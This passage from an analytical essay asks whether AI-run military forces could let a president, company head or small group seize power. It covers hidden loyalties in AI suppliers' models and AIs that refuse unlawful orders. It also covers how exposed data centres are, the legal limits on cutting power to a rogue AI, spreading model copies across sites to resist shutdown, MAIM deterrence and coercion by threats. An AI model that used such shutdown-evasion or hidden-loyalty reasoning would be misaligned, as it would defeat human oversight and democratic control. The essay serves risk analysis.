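| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |

Generals will object to the delays in the last column, because an army that can't fire in time may lose a war. Deputies could reduce the delays, but each deputy is another person a plotter could recruit. The middle column is also too optimistic, because it assumes the officials decide independently, and a president who appoints all of them can choose people who will agree with him.

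If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's 10,000 robots, a disloyal supplier would control 2,500 and might face the other 7,500. Dividing supply this way helps only if the other robots resist. If they do nothing, 2,500 may be enough. Davidson suggests that plotters might need only a tenth of a military's AI systems.

Armies also have practical reasons to prefer one supplier, since having fewer suppliers makes it easier to share data and train staff. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 software contracts into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Even if an army buys robots from four manufacturers, all four may use the same AI company's models to design them if that company is far ahead. The same hidden loyalty could then end up in all the robots.

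**AI that refuses unlawful orders.** Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. This would restore the check that soldiers provide now. But it is often unclear whether an order is lawful when it is given. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, so when President Yoon did so, a robot outside the National Assembly would have had less than three hours to judge whether his declaration was valid. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it wasn't and remove him from office.

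Narrower rules would be easier to apply. For example, a machine forbidden to use force against lawmakers wouldn't need to settle the constitutional question first. But plotters would look for steps that no rule covers, and Forethought admits that some actions that make a coup easier are legal. A leader could also give the machines false information, such as a report that terrorists had taken over the parliament.

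It is harder to settle what the machines should do after they refuse. If they stay in their depots, a small disloyal force can still win. If they go out to defend the constitution, software is deciding by itself to use force against people it classifies as usurpers, and an error or deception could start the coup it was meant to prevent. Most people would probably accept a machine that refuses an order long before they accepted one that intervenes. So human soldiers, or machines under other commanders, would still have to stop the plotters.

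**Using AI to defend.** Forethought also suggests using the best hacking AI to find and fix flaws before armies deploy autonomous weapons widely. Fixing the flaws may be harder than finding them. Officials in one weapons programme told GAO they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. An aircraft update needs more careful testing than an email update because a faulty one could kill someone. Until testing gets faster, attackers with the same AI could have months to exploit each flaw.

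Any of these protections could disappear if the leader they restrain has the power to remove them. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It also points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, but recent events make that protection look weak. Steckler reports that in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of Anthropic's AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded. Having several suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one of them, but it also lets the government choose the one that asks for the fewest restrictions.

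### Who benefits first as forces become automated?

The physical bottleneck weakens as states automate their forces, and it weakens first for heads of state. A president already has lawful command, and each job that passes from a person to a machine leaves one fewer person who could refuse his orders. He doesn't need complete automation. A fleet of 10,000 drones with one pilot each needs 10,000 people to cooperate at any given moment. With one supervisor for every 20 drones, it needs 500, and with one for every 1,000, it needs only 10, few enough for a president to choose personally.

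Senior officers benefit next, but only from the machines in their own units, and they still need other commanders not to intervene. A company head gains little until the army widely deploys weapons that use his software to make decisions. Before then, he can do little more than withhold his products. Outside hackers also have few machines worth stealing until then, and would probably find it harder to keep control of them. It is therefore useful to track how many people an army needs for each armed machine, and a legislature could demand this number every year without learning secrets about how the weapons work.

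## How exposed are the data centers and power supply behind an AI-run force?

The most capable AI models run in data centers, which can't move and need electricity, cooling, fibre-optic connections and technicians. Skeptics can therefore argue that the government could disable a group's robot army by switching off the data centers that run its software.

### How large and concentrated are the sites?

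Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the biggest sites can supply to their computers. San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average.

| Site | Capacity in November 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – |
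| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

Only about 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three sites is uncertain. Together, the three sites have about 2,800 MW, roughly an eighth of the total for American data centers of all kinds, which is around 24,000 MW according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis reported by ColoradoBiz.

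Most AI chips are somewhere else. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites it tracks held 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. (The 15 percent mentioned earlier comes from a different Epoch AI count.)

The company that uses a data center may not own it. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A competitor that rented computing to a chief executive could lock him out before the government acted.

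Whoever controls an AI-run force would need technicians to keep its data centers running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware.

### What happened when data centers lost power or came under attack

On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires did further damage.

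AWS first estimated that recovery would take "at least a day", according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). In April a further disruption took its whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates.

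The strikes harmed Amazon's customers much less than its buildings. Several banks and a ride-hailing company reported disruptions, but Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the early effects as local and limited. AWS says most customers moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. A few drones can therefore close a data center for more than six months, but the software that ran there can keep running on other machines if a copy exists.

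Replacing the building could take years. Epoch AI's database, *AI data centers*, shows the largest sites going from empty land to operation in less than two years, but their builders can order scarce equipment in advance. A high-capacity transformer, which changes the voltage of grid electricity, can now take up to four years to arrive, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). In 2020 it took months, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by advisers to the US government. A rich company might take a transformer from another of its projects, unless the government stopped it.

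Losing the grid for a day does much less harm. On 28 April 2025, a cascade of excessive voltage blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and grid operators took about 16 hours to restore the whole network. Large data centers mostly kept running on batteries and diesel generators.

A government can shut down computing sites by order, as China did in 2021 with Bitcoin mines, which are warehouses full of computers that earn digital currency. In June, officials in Sichuan province gave power companies about two days to stop supplying 26 suspected mines. Other provinces also closed mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell from 44 percent in May to around zero in July.

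By September it was back above 20 percent, apparently because some miners had continued in secret. Others had shipped their machines abroad. AI chips would be harder to relocate because they need much better cooling and faster connections to one another. Still, the case suggests that a determined government can close the sites it knows about within days, but that some of the computing will reappear elsewhere within months.

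### Could a government cut the power in time?

American officials would find it harder to act that fast. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. If the company refused to help, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. The paper is about rogue AI, but the same legal process would protect a disloyal chief executive until he openly attacked the state. Once he did, soldiers could enter the building without waiting for a power company to cut the electricity.

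Some of the equipment needed to cut power to data centers may soon exist for other reasons. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centers that draw 75 MW or more, to let the grid operator disconnect them in a power emergency. The law covers electricity shortages, so using the same switches against a coup would need separate legal authority.

Backup power gives the company more time. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Conventional data centers often store enough diesel for a day or two. A site the size of New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW for its computers and cooling. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would use about 310,000 litres an hour, nearly nine tanker lorries' worth. Police could easily stop the tankers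 delivering it. But if the company ran only a tenth of the site, a two-day supply of fuel would last about 20 days.

Some sites also routinely generate their own electricity. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used gas turbines to start Colossus 1 before the site had a full grid connection. The turbines make the site less dependent on the power company, but they need gas from a pipeline that someone else can shut off.

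Officials might hesitate to shut down data centers that other people also depend on. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, including postal banking and identity services. Most were still down ten days later. A government that shut a large cloud provider's sites to stop a coup could do similar damage to its own services. It could reduce the risk by keeping essential services elsewhere and practising the move, but it would have to do this before the crisis.

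A president is in a much stronger position than a company head, because the officials who would order a shutdown may answer to him. Private companies own most of the American grid and states regulate much of it, so he doesn't control it directly. But federal law lets his energy secretary order companies to supply electricity in an emergency. In May 2025, the Energy Department used this authority to keep a Michigan coal plant open when it was days from closing. A president could try to use the same authority to keep his data centers running. His opponents would then depend on judges, state officials and power workers willing to defy him, as Berlin's workers defied the Kapp plotters in 1920.

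### How much computing does a force need?

Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for about two months, but 16 similar chips are enough to run it. A group that already has a trained model can therefore still run it after losing its largest data center. The group could no longer train a better model quickly, but that would matter little in a coup that lasts three days.

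The computing needed to control a robot force grows with the number of robots. Suppose one server with eight H100 chips can steer ten machines at once. Ten is a guess, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

| Machines | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 10 MW |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 million | 800,000 | 1,000 MW |

On this assumption, the 10,000 drones that Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup would need about a hundredth of New Carlisle's power. Outside investigators already have trouble recognising sites that small. A million robots would need almost all of New Carlisle's power for as long as the occupation lasted. Exposed data centers are therefore a much bigger problem for a regime that has to hold a country than for plotters who only want to seize the capital.

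Plotters could also spread copies of the AI over several sites. If a government had a 90 percent chance of shutting any one site within a day, and each attempt were independent, it would have a 73 percent chance of shutting all of three sites in that time and a 35 percent chance of shutting all of ten. The attempts might not be independent, since one court order could cover every site a company uses. The plotters would have to put the copies in place beforehand and pay landlords who could switch them off.

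Wherever the copies run, their orders still have to reach the machines. A government could shut down mobile networks in the capital, as many governments have during protests, though its own police use them too.

Machines that carry their own software avoid this problem. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs entirely on the robot, without a network. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released that August, has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses up to 130 watts. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 50 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it would fit in that memory. A humanoid robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run the computer at full power for about 15 hours if it powered nothing else. A small FPV drone can still only run a much simpler model.

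A robot with on-board software could keep guarding a door after the data center went offline, but the force would lose the strong central AI that planned its moves and reacted to surprises. That would be a serious loss for a group whose only advantage was better AI than everyone else's, though plotters who had already captured the government might manage without it for a while.

### Could states deter each other by threatening data centers?

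Foreign governments might also try to stop a dangerous AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter each other from seeking total dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.) They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

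A worried state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, argues that the threat is realistic because leading data centers are too big and hot to bury easily.

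Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, argues that developers could restart from a saved copy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that developers could move training to another site.

The threat of a mere delay may not deter a state when the prize is so large. If a state values winning at 20 times what its project costs, it has reason to continue unless sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of stopping it, leaving aside the risk of war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state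 that carries on, because it has to spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs design their successors. MIRI objects that companies will automate research gradually, so no single step will clearly count as the trigger, and that the last stage might be too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this stage lasts months or years in most forecasts, and that vague threats can work. For example, the United States has hinted that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. But fully automated research would be harder to recognize than a failed power grid, because a foreign government would have to judge from spy reports how much of a company's research its AI was doing.

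The most serious objection is that attacking a data center could start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates these dangers and that agreed steps would make them more manageable. Even if they are right, that doesn't make a leader more willing to fire the missiles. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), prefer to make countries better able to withstand a rival's AI.

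The Gulf strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centers in some circumstances. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. But the United States was already bombing Iran, and the sites were in smaller countries without nuclear weapons. China would run a far greater risk if it attacked a data center in Indiana during peacetime.

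MAIM would do little to prevent a coup. It aims to stop a state from building a much better AI, but plotters might need only a model that their company or government already runs. A foreign government would have to discover the plot and then risk war to protect another country's constitution. It would have a stronger reason to act against a regime that spends years building gigawatts of computing and millions of robots, because that regime might threaten it next.

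## Can threats replace occupation?

When Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours, while German bombers flew over Copenhagen. Danish ministers, judges and police then ran the country under German supervision for more than three years. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, notes that Denmark came through the war almost unharmed by European standards, but that violence nonetheless made the Danes submit.

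The last reply to the skeptics is that a group could similarly control a country without policing it, by frightening the people who run it into obeying. The police and civil service would keep working and would pass on the group's orders through the usual channels. Denmark supports only part of this argument, because German troops stayed in the country throughout. A small group without an army would have to get the same obedience from threats alone.

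### What a threat needs in order to work

Schelling distinguishes between taking something by force and making somebody hand it over. Drones can kill a finance minister, but getting him to sign a decree requires his cooperation, which a threat might win.

Deterrence uses a threat to stop somebody from acting, while compellence uses one to make somebody act. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains the difference with two cars. One driver can block a road by parking on it, which leaves the other to decide whether to crash. Getting the parked car to move is harder, because the second driver must approach too fast to stop but still leave the first driver time to get out of the way.

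For a threat to work, the target must believe that the group can do the harm (capability) and that it would (credibility). He must also understand what the group wants and expect to be better off if he obeys. These last two conditions are harder to meet when the threat is meant to make him act (compellence) than when it is meant to stop him from acting (deterrence). "Stay where you are" is a clear demand, but "cooperate" could mean almost anything. The demand also needs a deadline that gives him enough time to obey, but not so much that he can ignore it. And he has to trust that the group won't demand more once he complies.

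Schelling illustrates the credibility problem with a scene from a film. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is hidden, until his mate points out that a dead man can't tell them. A group that threatens to wreck a country has the same problem if it wants to rule that country in working order.

### Does bombing make governments give in?

The best-known study of coercion by bombing is Robert Pape's 1996 book, *Bombing to Win*. It covers all 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, five of them in detail. For each campaign, Pape asked whether military pressure made the target accept the attacker's demands, and how much of that was due to bombing.

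*Hammer and Anvil*, Pape's 2022 article about the book, says that punishing civilians rarely if ever works and that killing leaders rarely wins political concessions. Bombing succeeds most often when it convinces a government that its military plan will fail, usually because the attacker's ground forces are also pressing it. Even then, coercion tends to take nearly as long and cost nearly as much as fighting to the end.

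Pape's clearest comparison is Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 didn't stop North Vietnam's campaign in the South, but similar bombing in 1972 led it to negotiate. The 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians, so punishing civilians can't explain the difference. He argues that North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which air power could stop.

Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, object that Pape counts bombing as a success only if the enemy gives in long before complete defeat, so the bombing of Germany in the Second World War counts as a failure even though it made the ground war much easier. Pape thinks Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave way over Kosovo in 1999 mainly because he feared a ground invasion. Venable and Lukasik say he moved towards a deal only after NATO began hitting targets deep inside Serbia, although diplomatic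 and economic pressure helped. But they agree with Pape that bombing civilians to turn them against their government is unlikely to work.

A small group would have far less firepower than the air forces in these cases. But most of those air forces wanted a nation at war to give up territory, whereas a small group might want only one person's signature. John Warden, a retired American air force colonel, criticised Pape in 1997 for concentrating on wars over territory, and his criticism partly applies here.

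### Ukraine under attack

Russia has been trying to break Ukrainian resistance with drones and missiles since 2022. By August 2026 the attacks had damaged or destroyed about 70 percent of Ukraine's generating capacity, according to Ednannia's *Communique Winter Starts Today* (2026). Ukraine expected to need about 18 gigawatts that winter but to be able to generate only 11.

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked 1,003 people in August and September 2026 what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to cut off their electricity, heat and sewage services. Seventy-seven percent would continue armed resistance, and 12 percent would accept any Russian demand, even one that looked like defeat (Grushetskyi 2026, *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts to leave Ukrainians without electricity*). In late October the figures were 76 and 15 percent (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrainians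 back retaliatory strikes on Russian refineries even if US halts aid*). When KIIS asked a similar question in October 2022, 86 percent wanted to fight on and 10 percent wanted negotiations, even with concessions.

KIIS also regularly asks people how long they are prepared to endure the war. This answer has moved much more.

| Survey in 2026 | "As long as necessary" |
|---|---|
| Late January | 65% |
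| Mid-February | 52% |
| Early March | 54% |
| April | 48% |
| July–August | 61% |
| Late October | 63% |

The 17-point drop between January and April is far too large to be sampling error. It followed a very cold winter with long power cuts, so the strikes may have worn people down. But Babel's *52% of Ukrainians categorically oppose handing over the Donetsk region to Russia* (2026) reports that in January only 5 percent of respondents said they couldn't endure the war for long because of problems with power and heating. Censor.NET's *62% of Ukrainians oppose giving up Donbas in exchange for security guarantees* (2026) reports that KIIS found the decline came mainly from people who had been willing to trade the Donetsk region for security guarantees. These people may have been losing hope of a deal.

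Willingness to endure the war rose from 61 to 69 percent in Kyiv during a campaign of missile strikes on the city, and Grushetskyi thinks the strikes have made Ukrainians more determined. That is possible, but PONARS Eurasia (2026) says the war was also going better for Ukraine by the middle of the year, which would have encouraged people even without the strikes. The surveys leave out refugees abroad and people under Russian occupation, and wartime answers may be biased. Still, the bias would have to be huge for a majority to favor surrender when only 15 percent say they do.

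More Ukrainians would accept a limited demand. In October, 35 percent were open to giving up the Donbas in return for security guarantees, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (2026). That is more than twice the share who would accept whatever was demanded. The questions aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if clear demands and assurances matter.

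### Do nuclear threats work better?

A group might threaten something much worse than power cuts. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, tested whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's threats more effective, using more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to do something. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that states with nuclear weapons got their way 20 percent of the time, and states without them 32 percent. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 percent of the time.

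The nuclear states succeeded 10 times, which implies about 50 attempts, so six more successes would have closed the gap. The data therefore don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they give no sign of a large advantage either.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that threats work better when a state could seize what it wants and when carrying out the threat would do the state little harm. Nuclear weapons are no use for seizing things, and using them would do the state enormous harm. A small group with any weapon of mass harm would have the same two problems, since it couldn't use the weapon to run a ministry, and using it would unite almost everyone against the group.

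The main criticism is that success rates can't measure power if powerful states ask for more. In an example from a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a strong state demands 90 percent of what is in dispute and a weak one demands 30 percent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state still gains three times as much. Matthew Kroenig, who used a different dataset, found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents tended to do better in crises, and he defends this result in another Duck of Minerva post. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley adds, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings may depend on arbitrary choices, such as which side counts as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis.

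Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, separate threats the target could foresee from those that surprised it. A weak or uncommitted state can avoid a crisis it foresees, so the crises that still occur are between fairly evenly matched states, and either could win. A state can't avoid a surprise, so a large advantage in the power to do harm should count for more. They put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent. A threat from a small group would probably be a surprise, so it might succeed more often than the average nuclear threat, provided the government believed it.

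### What happens when a small group makes the threat?

A government that gets a threat from strangers will want proof, and providing it reveals information the government can use against them. If a group blacks out one city to show that it could black out ten, engineers learn which flaw to look for. If it kills one minister with a drone, the others move somewhere safer and the police start looking for the workshop where the drone was made. A convincing demonstration of a weapon of mass harm might itself be an atrocity, after which the government might care only about destroying the group.

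An attack on infrastructure can do a lot of damage but give the attacker little control, as happened in Costa Rica. In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti disabled computers at the finance ministry and then at other agencies, and tax and customs systems were down for weeks. Conti demanded $10 million, raised this to $20 million, and announced that it was determined to overthrow the government. The government refused to pay, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders. The president stayed in office, and Conti had nobody in Costa Rica who could take over.

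The government can also attack the group if it knows the group's location. A company head and his data centers have known addresses. An anonymous group is safer, but it has to communicate its demands, which can help investigators identify it. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", posted bombs to people in the United States for 17 years without the FBI identifying him. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper published his essay against modern technology. *The Washington Post* published it, his brother recognised the ideas and style, and FBI agents arrested him the following April.

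AI could have disguised Kaczynski's writing style, but a demand for power gives investigators a clue however it is written, because they can ask who would benefit. If a group making threats wants to rule openly, somebody has to take office, and the group is no longer anonymous. It could instead rule through a frightened president, but his cabinet, parliament or generals might notice and replace him with somebody who refuses its demands.

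### When is it worth giving in?

Suppose a group threatens a harm that would cost the target 100, and demands a concession that would cost him 10. If he refuses, there is a 30 percent chance that the group carries out the threat. If he yields, there is still a 5 percent chance that the harm happens anyway, through bad faith or an accident. The expected costs are

refusing: 0.30 × 100 = 30

yielding: 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15

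So he should yield. In general, yielding is cheaper when

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*

where *C* is the cost of the concession, *H* is the cost of the harm, and *p* and *q* are the chances of the harm if he refuses and if he yields. The same threat would fail if the concession cost 40. If the group wants the whole state, and losing it would cost the target 80, obedience has to reduce the chance of harm by more than 80 percentage points. Few threats are that credible and come with a promise that reliable.

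Now suppose that the group may repeat its demand and threat each time he yields. If the chance of this is *r* and he keeps yielding, he can expect 1/(1 − *r*) demands in total, and he loses 15 on each. The table assumes that if he refuses the first demand, the group makes no more, whether or not it carries out the threat.

| Chance of another demand after each concession | Expected number of demands | Cost of always yielding | Cost of refusing at the start |
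|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 5 | 75 | 30 |

Once another demand is more likely than not, the target does better to refuse the first one. A group that wants to govern has to keep making demands, so it can't credibly promise to stop.

Each demand also gives investigators clues. Even if a demand had only a 1 percent chance of leading them to the group, the group would have about a 5 percent chance of staying hidden after 300 demands, and a government makes that many decisions very quickly.

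### Threatening officials one at a time

Threats work better against individuals, because an official suffers the threatened harm personally while the rest of the country bears most of the loss from conceding. In the example above, suppose he bears only 1 of the 10 lost by conceding. He then loses 6 from each demand instead of 15, and is better off yielding each time unless the chance of another demand is above 80 percent. If he plans to retire next year, he may not care about later demands at all.

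A group can also exploit what officials expect of one another, much as coup plotters do with soldiers. Suppose it threatens 100 officials but can harm only five, and each considers being harmed ten times as bad as obeying. An official is then better off refusing only if his chance of being harmed is below 10 percent. If everybody refuses, that chance is 5 percent, but if only five refuse, the group can harm all of them. An official should therefore yield if he expects fewer than 50 people, including himself, to refuse. A weak group could control all 100 if each expected the others to yield. The officials could end that control by telling one another about the threats and refusing together.

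The drug trafficker Pablo Escobar shows how much such threats can achieve. In the 1980s his organisation killed judges, police officers and politicians to stop Colombia from extraditing traffickers to the United States, and in 1990 it kidnapped prominent journalists for the same purpose. In June 1991 the assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians, and Escobar surrendered the same day to a prison built to his wishes. Bribes and public weariness with the violence probably helped him too. But he never governed Colombia. He escaped in 1992, police killed him in 1993, and Colombia brought back extradition in 1997.

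Vladimiro Montesinos, the real head of Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, gained more lasting power through blackmail. He bribed judges, members of Congress and the owners of television channels, and secretly filmed many of the payments, which gave the recipients good reason to stay loyal. Advanced AI could help someone like him by searching millions of private messages for secrets and tracking who had obeyed. But Montesinos started with the president's trust and the intelligence service's money. In September 2000 a television channel showed a video of him paying an opposition congressman, and within about ten weeks President Alberto Fujimori had fled to Japan and lost office.

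**Automatic retaliation.** Officials might also doubt that a group would carry out a threat after its members had been arrested. The group could reply that the harm would follow automatically. Schelling thinks American warnings against putting missiles in Cuba failed partly because the threatened response was not automatic in this way. But the group has to be able to stop the harm, or the target would gain nothing by obeying. If its members can stop it, police who capture them might be able to as well. The group also has to convince the government that the mechanism exists without revealing how to disable it. Automatic retaliation therefore suits a simple deterrent threat, such as "do not attack us", better than a long series of orders.

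### What could a group get by threats?

Threats work best for winning a single concession that the target can make quickly and can't easily take back, such as a payment or the release of a prisoner. The threat may not need to be violent. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against American wishes. According to Schelling, President Truman told the French leader, Charles de Gaulle, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and this worked because the army depended completely on those supplies. The head of a company whose AI runs much of a government could also threaten to withdraw the AI. The government would have little excuse to respond with soldiers, although it might pass a law to take over the company.

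Plotters can also use threats to paralyse a government for a few days. If someone threatens a general's family during a coup, the plotters may succeed if he just waits until morning, even if he never joins them. He gives up very little by waiting.

Once plotters hold the capital, they can use threats to gain time. They then need only to deter the army from attacking, which is easier than forcing anyone to act. Threats therefore help most when a group also has another way to seize power.

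Lasting rule requires millions of people to keep obeying orders that change every day, and someone to check that they do. Germany managed this in Denmark as long as the Danish government could accept its demands. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and stopped governing. Danish civil servants kept the ministries running, but the German army had to declare martial law and send its own soldiers to enforce it.
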